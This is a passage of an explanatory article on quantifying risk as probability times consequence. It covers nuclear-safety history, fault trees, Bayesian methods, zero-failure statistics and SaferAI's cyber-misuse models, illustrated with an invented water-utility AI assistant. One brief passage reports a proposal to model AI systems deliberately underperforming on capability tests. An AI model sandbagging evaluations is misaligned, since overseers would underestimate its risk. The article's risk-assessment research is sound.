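# Risk as likelihood times consequence, and its limits for AI hazards

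## The formula and the terms it uses

In safety engineering, risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, usually by multiplying the two. An accident that has a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening this year and would cost $1 million carries a risk of $10,000 for the year. Nuclear regulators and insurers have worked with these two quantities for decades, and people who build or regulate artificial intelligence now use them too.

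That $10,000 is an average. If a hundred identical plants ran the same chance for a year, about one of them would have the accident, and its bill divided among the hundred comes to $10,000 each. Where a hazard can lead to several different outcomes, the analyst multiplies the probability p of each by its consequence c and adds up the results:

expected loss = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

TU Delft's engineering textbook page *Definition of Risk* explains that engineers generally state probability per year and damage in money, so risk is expressed in euros per year. Deaths per year would work just as well. A "risk of 12" is meaningless without a unit and a period.

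A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as an AI model that sometimes gives wrong operating advice. A scenario is a specific chain of events that leads from the hazard to a harm. Likelihood is how probable an event is, or how often people expect it to happen, over a stated period or number of uses. Consequence, or severity, is the size of the harm if the event happens. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) uses the ocean to show how a hazard differs from a risk. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small aboard the *Queen Elizabeth*.

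It is easy to confuse hazard with risk in AI. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, complain that most published attempts to estimate AI risk only measure what models can do. A model's score on a test of hacking skill is a useful input to a risk calculation, but it doesn't measure how likely the model is to cause harm or how much harm would result.

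### An assistant in a water utility's control room

In an invented example, a water utility installs an AI assistant in its control room. The assistant is built on a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task and was not designed for waterworks). It recommends actions, and human operators decide whether to follow them. It makes 200,000 recommendations a year, of which 0.1%, or 200, would do harm if followed. The operators fail to catch 1% of these, so they act on two harmful recommendations a year.

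Of every 10,000 such errors, 9,999 cost the utility $20,000 each, and the remaining one is a disaster that costs $500 million.

| Scenario | How often | Loss each time | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | about twice a year | $20,000 | about $40,000 a year |
| Disaster | once in 5,000 years | $500 million | $100,000 a year |
| Both | | | about $140,000 a year |

The disaster will probably never happen at this utility, but it accounts for more than two thirds of the expected loss. A manager who carefully recorded losses for ten years would most likely find that they averaged about $40,000 a year and conclude that the analyst had exaggerated.

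The expected loss of $140,000 a year can be used to compare risks and to decide how much to spend on safeguards. If an old pump costs the utility an expected $60,000 a year in breakdowns, the assistant is, on average, the more expensive problem. If better training would halve the share of harmful recommendations that operators miss, from 1% to 0.5%, expected loss would fall by $70,000 a year, so by this measure the training is worth buying at $50,000 a year but not at $90,000. A mechanical lock that prevented only the disaster would be worth up to $100,000 a year, although it would very likely go a century without being needed.

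Cost-benefit analysts estimate a facility's expected consequence per year and add it to the facility's other costs, according to *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, Griesmeyer and Okrent's review of proposals for nuclear safety goals. The review also discusses a limit on the money spent per unit of risk reduced, since past some point the money would buy more safety elsewhere.

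It also gives an example of how the calculation can go wrong. Analysts who counted only local health effects found it cheaper to build taller smokestacks at fossil-fuel plants than to remove more sulphur from the smoke. The taller stacks kept sulphur dioxide in the air longer, so more of it turned to sulphate and fell as acid rain far away. The analysts' arithmetic was correct, but they had left distant harm out of c.

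### What the standards and the law say

None of the main official definitions of risk specifies multiplication. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many international product-safety standards, defines risk as a "combination" of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, uses almost the same words. A combination can be a product, a pair of numbers left unmultiplied, or a square on a risk matrix, the grid that assigns a priority to each pairing of a likelihood category with a severity category.

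The AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, comes closer to the formula. It defines risk as a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. The definition does not prescribe multiplication, although that is the obvious way to get the single number that "composite measure" suggests.

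Unlike the other definitions, the one in ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk in organisations, mentions neither probability nor severity. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good surprises as well as bad ones. A utility using this definition could list both the savings it hopes to get from the assistant and a poisoned reservoir as risks.

Partly for that reason, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, take the overall structure of their process from ISO 31000 but prefer Guide 51 for the content of the process, because Guide 51 is about preventing harm to people. Touzet and colleagues agree, and add that ISO 31000 mainly concerns risks to the organisation itself, whereas much of the harm from advanced AI would fall on everyone else. This seems right for a water supply, since the people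 who drink the water are not the ones who bought the assistant.

Except for ISO 31000, the official texts require an assessor to consider both likelihood and severity. US auditors have checked government assessments of AI in critical infrastructure for both. An assessor who goes on to multiply the two has to justify doing so.

### Farmer's curve and the Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers argued over the formula long before anyone applied it to AI. At first they could estimate the consequences of an accident but not its likelihood. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. The US Atomic Energy Commission replied that the probability was "exceedingly low", but conceded that nobody knew, or ever would know, exactly how low. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts how opponents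 of nuclear power used the consequence figures, while the commission had no credible probability to offer in response.

In 1967, F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, proposed a way to judge reactors by both the likelihood and the consequence of accidents. Regulators at the time used a fixed list of accidents that a reactor had to withstand, which Farmer thought was arbitrary. He drew a graph with the size of an accident, measured by the release of radioactive iodine-131, on the horizontal axis and its frequency on the vertical axis. He then added a limit line that sloped down to the right, so larger releases had to be rarer.

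The rule is plain multiplication only if that line has a slope of −1 on a graph with logarithmic scales. Frequency times consequence is then constant, so a release ten times as large must be ten times as rare. Farmer's line had a slope of −1.5, so a release ten times as large had to be about 32 times as rare (10 to the power 1.5). Large accidents could therefore contribute less to the total risk than small ones. Wellock writes that Farmer made the line steeper because he believed the public minded one large accident more than many small ones. Griesmeyer and Okrent note that later British papers used a slope of −1, which restores the simple product.

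In the water utility, the consequence of the disaster is 25,000 times that of an ordinary error. A line of slope −1 drawn through the ordinary error would require the disaster to be 25,000 times as rare, and Farmer's slope would require it to be about four million times as rare. In the example it is roughly 10,000 times as rare, so the assistant fails the first test by a factor of 2.5 and Farmer's by a factor of about 400.

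The first large attempt to calculate such curves for real plants was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), directed by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. American commercial reactors had not yet had an accident with a significant release of radioactivity, so the team could not estimate the frequency of such accidents from past ones. Instead, the team used fault trees, which are diagrams that break a system failure down into combinations of smaller failures, such as a stuck valve and a broken pump, whose probabilities engineers can estimate separately.

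The study's summary describes risk as involving both the likelihood and the consequences of an event, without multiplying them. For example, it lists a driver's yearly chance of injury (about one in 130) separately from the chance of death (about one in 4,000). It presents the main results as curves that show how often accidents kill at least a given number of people, comparing 100 reactors with dam failures and air crashes. But it also gives an average, one chance in 5 billion per person per year of dying in a reactor accident, which is much easier to remember than a curve.

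Critics attacked the study harshly. A review panel praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and criticized the summary for passing over the uncertainty in its probabilities, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 1979 the commission withdrew part of its support. Two months later, the accident at Three Mile Island restored the study's reputation, because it involved small leaks of coolant and operator error, both of which the study had identified as important routes to a meltdown. This is good evidence that listing and decomposing scenarios can find real weaknesses, but much weaker evidence that the probabilities were right, since one accident can hardly confirm a figure of one in several billion.

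### Kaplan and Garrick's objection

Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, two American engineering consultants, took up the definition itself in 1981. A risk analysis, in their view, answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer is a row in a table, made up of a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x, and the risk is the whole table:

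R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

They found "probability times consequence" misleading as a definition and preferred "probability *and* consequence". With a single scenario, the product can be the same for a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance. The utility's $500 million disaster contributes $100,000 a year to expected loss, and so would a faulty valve that cost $20,000 five times a year. A maintenance budget can cover the valve but not the disaster.

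With many scenarios, the product becomes an average over all of them. Kaplan and Garrick insist that the risk is the whole curve, usually called an exceedance curve, which shows how likely the damage is to reach or exceed each level, and not the average. To draw it, the analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up their probabilities, starting with the worst. The utility's curve has only two steps: a loss of at least $20,000 about twice a year, and a loss of at least $500 million once in 5,000 years.

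This weakens the formula less than it may seem to. Kaplan and Garrick show how to reduce a curve to one number, by assigning a weight to each size of loss and taking the average, but they object to the information this loses. They also admit that two curves can cross, in which case neither risk is simply the larger. Somebody still has to choose between the two designs, and it is reasonable to want the expected loss when choosing. The problem arises when a report gives the $140,000 figure without the table.

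A second complication is the meaning of "probability". Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for how often something happens over many trials, and "probability" for how confident a person is, given what that person knows. The example's figure of one disaster per 10,000 errors is a frequency that no real utility could have observed. An analyst might be able to say only that she is 90% sure the frequency is no higher than one in 1,000. At one in 1,000, the disaster would contribute $1 million a year to the expected loss instead of $100,000. To show this uncertainty, Kaplan and Garrick draw a family of curves, each labelled with the analyst's confidence that the true curve lies no higher.

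Two people can therefore face the same hazard and correctly state different risks. Kaplan and Garrick describe a case in Los Angeles in which someone put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. Not knowing about the snake, he would have said that reaching inside was not risky. Similarly, a developer that knows of a fault in its model may state a different risk from a utility that does not know of it.

Critics of the *Reactor Safety Study* had objected that the list of possible accidents is endless, so any finite list is incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick answered by adding a row called "other" for the scenarios nobody had listed, and giving it a probability like the rest. They had some evidence, because no such scenario had happened in all the years of operation so far. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives a way to estimate the row's probability from that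 record.

This is a fair reply for a fleet of similar reactors, but a much weaker one for AI, because the clean record is short and a new version of the model may behave differently from the one that produced the record. The method also assumes that engineers can identify most ways of failing in advance. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes that assumption as a poor fit for large language models, which work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that mask the error. The water utility's table has only two rows because it is an invented example. A real utility would first have to work out what the rows are, and its "other" row might well be the largest.

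## Breaking a hazard into steps that can be estimated

Once the utility has a list of scenarios, it has to estimate the likelihood of each. A likelihood is meaningful only if the analyst has specified the event, the period and the unit of exposure, such as one recommendation, one site or one flight hour.

An engineer could truthfully give three different failure rates for the control-room assistant, depending on what counts as a failure. The assistant gives harmful advice once in 1,000 recommendations, operators follow harmful advice once in 100,000, and the $500 million disaster results once in a billion.

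The unit of exposure matters just as much. These are all correct likelihoods for the same disaster:

| Unit of exposure | Likelihood of the disaster |
|---|---|
| One recommendation | 1 in 1 billion |
| One utility for one year | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 utilities for one year | about 1 in 5 |

A vendor has every reason to quote the top row. A national water regulator should ask for the bottom one.

Aviation has the same problem. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent a safe landing to be rarer than one per billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) restates this as one catastrophe every 114,155 aircraft-years, which assumes that an aircraft flies all 8,760 hours of the year. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year would take about 333,000 years to log a billion hours, but a fleet of 10,000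 such airliners would take about 33 years.

Analysts also have to distinguish frequencies from probabilities. The operators act on two harmful recommendations a year. This is a frequency, so it can be larger than one. If the errors are unrelated, the probability of at least one in a given year is about 86%. Multiplying 86% by $20,000 would give $17,000 a year instead of $40,000, because it would leave out every error after the first each year.

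### The formula with its steps written out

The longer version of the formula starts with an event that somebody can count and follows it to the harm:

risk = sum over all scenarios of (f × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ × c)

Here f is how often the starting event happens in the period, and c is the harm at the end. Each p is the probability of one later step, given that all the earlier steps have happened. For the utility's disaster, the starting event is a recommendation:

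200,000 a year × 0.001 (harmful) × 0.01 (missed) × 0.0001 (disastrous) × $500 million = $100,000 a year

The result is still $100,000. The utility would have had very little evidence for estimating the yearly chance of a $500 million disaster directly, but it can look for evidence on each of these numbers separately. It can count the assistant's recommendations in its logs. Engineers can check a sample to estimate how many are harmful, and managers can plant wrong ones to see how many the operators miss. Only the 0.0001 has to rest mainly on engineering judgement.

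Murray and colleagues warn that splitting a step too finely can make the estimate worse, as well as adding work. An expert asked whether a skilled attacker will get into a network can draw on everything she knows about how attackers get in. If the analyst splits the question into three named routes, her answer no longer covers a fourth. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for the same small step, so the combined estimate may not describe any attack that could really happen. The paper's rule is to split a step until an expert can estimate it, but to stop if choosing the sub-steps would add more error than it removes.

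### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers usually draw the steps as a tree. An event tree starts with an event such as a harmful recommendation and works forward, branching wherever more than one thing could happen next. The operators either catch the error or miss it. If they miss it, the plant suffers either ordinary damage or a disaster. The analyst assigns a probability to each branch and multiplies the probabilities along each path.

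A fault tree, the kind of diagram used in the *Reactor Safety Study*, works backward from a disaster to its possible causes. The analyst joins causes with AND if the disaster needs all of them, and with OR if any one is enough. For two independent causes, the analyst multiplies the probabilities under an AND, and under an OR adds them and subtracts their product. If an intruder has a 30% chance of getting in by deceiving an employee and an independent 20% chance of getting in through a software flaw, the overall chance is 44%, which is the sum of the two minus the 6% chance that both would work.

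These trees suit machines made of parts with known failure rates, such as the transformers and breakers in a power grid. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out that a modern AI model is hard to break into such parts, and that further training or a new release can change how it makes decisions. They compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it runs.

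The water utility avoids part of this difficulty by treating the whole model as a single component with an error rate of 0.1%. But that rate also depends on what the operators ask. If they consult the assistant during floods for the first time, the old rate may be badly wrong.

### A three-factor formula for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues also propose a short chain for harm from AI, which Murray and colleagues quote:

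P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability is misused, given that it exists) × P(harm occurs, given misuse)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model can do something dangerous, a 20% chance that somebody misuses the ability if it exists, and a 10% chance that the misuse causes harm. Multiplying these gives the scenario a probability of 1%. Because little failure data exists, Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to use broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than precise percentages, and to write down the evidence and assumptions behind each band.

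The formula makes it hard to pass off a capability test as a risk estimate, because the test informs only the first factor. But it has no separate factor for the number of attempts. If millions of people use a model, somebody will almost certainly misuse it, so the middle factor is close to 1 whether there is one attacker or ten thousand. The assessor then has to include the number of attackers in the third factor, where readers are unlikely to notice it.

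The first factor is also a probability in Kaplan and Garrick's sense, meaning a degree of confidence, whereas the assistant's 0.1% error rate is a frequency. Either every copy of the model has the capability or no copy does. The 1% in the example is therefore an average over two possibilities, a 2% risk and no risk, and better testing could show which is true.

### SaferAI's cyber risk models

SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, published a much more detailed attempt in December 2025. Its methodology paper sets out six steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies them to cyberattacks.

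1. Choose the scenarios. The methodology's categories of attacker, target and attack give 560 possible combinations. The cyber study settled on nine scenarios, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Two involve sabotage of critical infrastructure, a category that includes water systems.
2. Split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.
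3. Estimate the factors for attackers who get no significant help from AI, using incident reports and other historical data. This is the baseline.
4. Choose a test of AI ability to go with each factor. The team used Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities.
5. Ask experts what value each factor would take if attackers had a model that could solve the test's tasks up to a given difficulty. The increase over the baseline is the uplift.
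6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each factor from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $200,000 of damage per success, for a total of $20 million of damage a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by 20%, the total would slightly more than double, because 1.2 to the fourth power is about 2.07. A study that measured only the success rate would report a 20% increase.

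#### Human and simulated experts

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts gave estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. They covered only one of the nine models, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, because the work is slow. With ten factors and five levels of AI ability, each expert had as many as 50 estimates to make, and each estimate needed a range and a written explanation.

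For the other eight models, the team used simulated experts. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, five descriptions of cybersecurity specialists and asked it to make estimates as each one. One human expert then reviewed all the results for implausible values.

On the ransomware model, where the two groups can be compared, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps multiplied, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Murray and colleagues conclude that the simulated estimates of total risk may be systematically too low.

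Neither group was fully consistent. An expert who disagrees with the others should usually give a wider range, but the correlation between the width of an expert's range and the distance from the group's average varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One human expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less uplift from a more capable AI, although they had been told that this AI could also do all the easier tasks.

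The team also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers. They sent one cybersecurity expert twelve baseline probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. This suggests that a reviewer would catch large mistakes, but the test was small, and it can't show that the estimates he accepted were right.

#### What the nine models found

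In seven of the nine models, expected yearly damage was higher than the baseline when attackers had the best AI of October 2025. Amateur phishing had the largest proportional increase. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical AI that could reliably do all the tasks in both tests. None of the four factors was the main cause of the increase in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause.

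The team included only scenarios in which they expected AI to give attackers noticeable help, so the seven-out-of-nine count is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general.

In the remaining two models, espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected damage fell. Part of the reason was that the simulated experts thought AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, and this alone can lower an average. For quantities such as damage, the method calculates the average as

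(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline damage per attack ranges from $0.4 million to $9.6 million, with a most likely value of $1 million and an average of $2.3 million. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to $1.2 million but gives a range of only $0.8 million to $2.2 million, the average falls to $1.3 million. The model's risk estimate then falls even though the expert judged that AI makes the typical attack worse.

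Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They think the results can still help with comparisons, such as which risks deserve attention first. That seems reasonable for large differences between scenarios, but the two falls in damage suggest that even the direction of a result can depend on how the experts set their ranges.

The models also leave out developers' safeguards and any new defences that companies might adopt in response to the threat, both of which would reduce the damage. They assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, on the grounds that determined people can still get past the safeguards.

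### A measured multiplier

SaferAI's multipliers are judgements, but a 2026 randomized trial measured one for laboratory novices working with help from AI. The trial estimated that this help multiplied their success by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a drop in success of about a quarter to more than a doubling, including no effect.

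Uncertainty grows quickly over a chain of steps. If a project had three such steps and AI multiplied the chance of success at each by the same amount, the best estimate of 1.4 per step would give a 2.7-fold increase for the whole project, but the ends of the interval would give multipliers from 0.4 to 18. (An 18-fold increase would be possible only if the project had been unlikely to succeed without AI, since no probability can exceed 100%.) An analyst who used only the 1.4 estimate would hide nearly all of this uncertainty.

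The trial can't confirm or refute the cyber estimates, since laboratory work is a different skill, but it gives some idea of how hard it is to estimate even one multiplier. Murray and colleagues want more such controlled studies, but note that nobody can run a realistic one on elite state hackers, and that a trial can test only AI systems that already exist. They plan to publish predictions before future cyber trials and compare them with the results.

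### Scenarios that nobody lists

Leaving a scenario out of the sum has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Suppose the water utility has overlooked a way for the assistant to cause $1 billion of damage, with a chance of one in 10,000 a year. The true expected loss is $240,000 a year, but the utility's table still shows $140,000.

A single scenario can also leave out routes to failure. Analysts can add a "leak" term for routes that are not in the diagram, much as Kaplan and Garrick added an "other" row to the whole table. If the listed routes give a 1% chance of failure, a leak of 0.5% raises it to about 1.5%. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the term is important and that they have not included every path, but they set it to zero for simplicity. A leak is hard to estimate because it covers what the analyst hasn't thought of, but zero is almost certainly too low.

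A multiplier also needs a baseline, which new kinds of attack may lack. If amateurs have never attacked a certain kind of industrial plant, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and any multiple of zero is zero, so the analyst has to estimate the new number from scratch. SaferAI's selection also favoured attacks that were already common. Murray and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for a forecast of the next 12 months, since entirely new scenarios are probably a small part of the risk over so short a time, but this argument is weaker for longer forecasts.

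One remedy is to search more systematically. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors work through a model's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. The assessors then trace paths from the model to possible harms and from the harms back to the model. Wisakanto and colleagues also recommend leaving a generous margin for risks that nobody foresees. Murray and colleagues consider the search systematic but say that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios, each of which someone then has to estimate.

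Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe suggested that many current methods therefore give only a lower bound on risk. A lower bound can show that a safeguard is worth adopting, but not that a system is safe enough to use.

### Steps that fail together

Analysts have to estimate the probability of each step in the chain given that the earlier steps have happened. They often instead multiply probabilities that they estimated separately, which is correct only if the steps are independent.

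Suppose the utility's 1% miss rate comes from two operators who check each recommendation in turn, and each misses 10% of the harmful ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they miss exactly the same cases, the second check catches nothing new, and together they still miss 10%. The utility would then act on 20 harmful recommendations a year instead of two, and its expected loss would be $1.4 million instead of $140,000. Testing each operator alone would not reveal the difference, because each misses 10% in both cases.

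The operators might miss the same cases because they have had the same training and look at the same instruments. A wrong recommendation with a plausible explanation is likely to convince both of them. Replacing one operator with a second AI model might not help if the two models learned from similar data.

The steps in an attack can depend on each other too. Jackson and colleagues write that most current models assume the steps are independent, and that this is "rarely justified" because an AI that is good at one part of an attack is likely to be good at others. Touzet and colleagues also find that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook dependence.

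The cyber study deals with some of this. Experts estimated the chance of each step for a stated level of AI ability, assuming the previous step had succeeded. Each run of the simulation drew all its values from one expert, so it never combined one expert's high estimate of the number of attackers with another's low estimate of damage. However, the methodology leaves out the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success, even though more people are likely to try an attack that works.

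Ignoring that link can make an estimate much too low. For example, two futures might be equally likely, one in which 100 attackers each make one attempt with a 1% chance of success, and another in which 1,000 attackers each make one with a 10% chance. On average, they would succeed once in the first future and 100 times in the second, so the expected number of successes is 50.5. An analyst who averaged the number of attackers (550) and the chance of success (5.5%) separately and then multiplied the averages would get about 30.

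Dependence can also lower the risk. The intruder with a 30% chance by one route and a 20% chance by another had a 44% chance overall because the routes were independent. If the second route worked only at companies where the first worked too, the overall chance would be 30%. Assuming independence usually understates the risk when an attacker needs several things to go right, and overstates it when any one of them is enough.

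### Bayesian networks and what they cost

A Bayesian network is a diagram that includes these dependencies. Each node is an uncertain quantity, and arrows run from causes to effects. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values its causes can take.

For the two operators, the analyst could add a node for whether a harmful recommendation looks convincing. Suppose 10% of them do, and that each operator misses 82% of the convincing ones but only 2% of the rest. Each still misses 10% overall. If their mistakes are otherwise unrelated, the chance that both miss is

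(0.10 × 0.82 × 0.82) + (0.90 × 0.02 × 0.02) = 0.068

So 6.8% of harmful recommendations get through, or about 14 a year. The network can also update its estimates as evidence arrives. Once the first operator has missed an error, the chance that the error was a convincing one rises from 10% to 82%, so the utility has much less reason to rely on the second operator.

SaferAI's cyber models are already simple Bayesian networks. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a node for the possibility that tests underestimate what an AI can do, either because the testers didn't try hard enough or the AI deliberately underperformed. Every factor in every model relies on such tests, so this mistake would make all the estimates too low at once. They expect this uncertainty to outweigh any other in the models.

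Modelling how factors depend on each other requires many extra estimates. Five factors have 10 pairs that might be related, and ten factors have 45. The probability tables grow even faster. A yes-or-no node with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities. Jackson and colleagues add that standard networks can't contain loops, so these networks can't directly show attackers and defenders reacting to each other. Jackson and colleagues also warn that the extra estimates may be so uncertain that the more complicated model is no better. For the control room, someone would have to find out what share of errors look convincing, and the utility sees only 200 harmful recommendations a year.

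Participants in the same workshop favoured building several rough models with different assumptions and comparing them. Models that give different estimates of a risk may still lead to the same decision. If the operators' combined miss rate is 1%, the utility's mechanical lock is worth $100,000 a year and the extra training $70,000. If the rate is 10%, the lock is worth $1 million a year and the training $700,000, so the lock is worth more in both cases.

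## Estimating likelihood when there is no failure record

The water utility could estimate how often its assistant gives harmful advice because it had examples to count. But many events in a risk calculation have never happened. Suppose the utility tests a new assistant on 3,000 questions and its engineers find no harmful answers. The observed error rate of zero would make the expected loss zero too, but the assistant may just not have failed yet.

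### The rule of three

One way to deal with a clean record is to ask how high the error rate could be before the record became surprising. If each answer has a probability p of being harmful, and the answers are independent, the chance of n harmless answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The analyst looks for the rate at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

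p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives an upper 95% confidence bound on the rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report on more than 30 patients with no complications. After 100 operations without a death, a surgeon can rule out only a death rate above 3%.

The utility's 3,000 clean tests rule out an error rate above 0.1%. Ruling out lower rates takes many more tests:

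| Error rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Expected loss at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $140,000 a year |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $14,000 a year |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $140 a year |

An assistant with an error rate of one in a million would pass all 3,000 tests 99.7% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would pass them all 5% of the time. The clean record is therefore compatible with an expected loss of $140 a year and with one of $140,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without an error, which is as many answers as the assistant would give in 15 years of normal use. At one minute per answer, an engineer would need 50,000 hours to check them.

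The likelihood of the disaster is even harder to confirm. To show that it follows no more than one recommendation in a billion, the utility would need three billion recommendations without a disaster, or 15,000 years of use. Splitting the chain into steps doesn't help here, because the uncertain step is the one in 10,000 chance that an error the operators miss becomes a disaster. Confirming that figure would take 30,000 missed errors without a disaster, which at two a year also takes 15,000 years.

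Analysts should also be careful about multiplying these bounds. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism compounds, so the result is more cautious than the 95% label suggests. Suppose the utility plants 300 harmful recommendations and the operators catch all of them, which puts the 95% upper bound on their miss rate at 1%. Multiplying this by the 0.1% bound gives an upper bound of one missed error per 100,000 recommendations. If both rates were really that high, the chance of two clean records would be 5% of 5%, or one in 400.

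### Bayesian estimates from zero failures

The rule of three gives an upper limit, but an expected loss needs an average. Bayes' theorem can provide one if the analyst first states a prior, which is a distribution showing how plausible each error rate seemed before the tests. A convenient family of priors, the beta distributions, works like an imaginary earlier record of a failures and b successes. After n real tests without a failure, the average estimate of the rate is

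a / (a + b + n)

The 18th-century French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, which amounts to one imaginary failure and one imaginary success. The British statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior equivalent to half of each. Their estimates for the utility differ by a factor of two:

| Method | Error rate after 3,000 clean tests | Expected loss |
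|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0 | $0 |
| Jeffreys average | about 1 in 6,000 | about $23,000 a year |
| Laplace average | about 1 in 3,000 | about $47,000 a year |
| Rule of three (upper bound) | 1 in 1,000 | $140,000 a year |

Statisticians call the Laplace and Jeffreys priors "noninformative" because they are supposed to have little influence on the answer compared with the data. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object that with zero failures the choice between such priors has a large effect on the answer. Both priors are also implausible as beliefs, since they assign a 50% chance to a failure rate above 50%, and a utility that believed this about the assistant wouldn't test it.

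Winkler and colleagues recommend using existing knowledge. In their example, a dye that radiologists inject before a scan causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors try a new dye on 167 patients and see no reactions. The rule of three puts the new dye's risk at up to 1.8%, or 12 times the old one's, but it would be strange to reject the new dye on that basis. Winkler and colleagues instead start from a prior whose average is the old dye's risk, with a 95% chance that the new risk is below five times that. After accounting for the 167 patients, the average falls to 0.022%.

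That is a sevenfold drop from 0.15%, which is a lot to conclude from 167 patients. If the new dye were as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions. The estimate falls so far because the prior puts most of its weight on rates very close to zero. Another prior with the same average could have given a much higher figure. An informative prior is still better than one that ignores what is already known, but a report should show how the estimate changes with the shape of the prior.

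A high estimate can also be less cautious than a low one. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder depended on the test's false-positive rate. It was 1.8% using the rule of three's upper bound for that rate, and 5.3% using an average rate based on expert opinion as well as the record. A utility faces the same problem when an alarm sounds for the first time, because overestimating the false-alarm rate makes the staff more likely to ignore a real warning.

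An engineer may be able to state one belief about an error rate but not a whole distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the most pessimistic distribution consistent with that belief. *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to self-driving cars. Suppose the utility's engineer is 90% sure before the tests that the error rate is at most one in 100,000, and wants to know how sure she can be afterwards that it is at most one in 10,000.

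The least favourable distribution that fits her belief puts 90% of the probability at exactly one in 100,000 and the other 10% just above one in 10,000, where an unacceptable assistant would have the best chance of passing. Her confidence after n clean tests is then at least

0.9 × (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ ÷ [0.9 × (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ]

After 3,000 clean tests this is 92%, hardly more than the 90% she started with, and after 30,000 it is over 99%. The method prevents her from gaining confidence through assumptions she never meant to make. However, it does not check her initial 90%, and with 3,000 tests nearly all of the final confidence comes from it.

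### Two arguments from 1993

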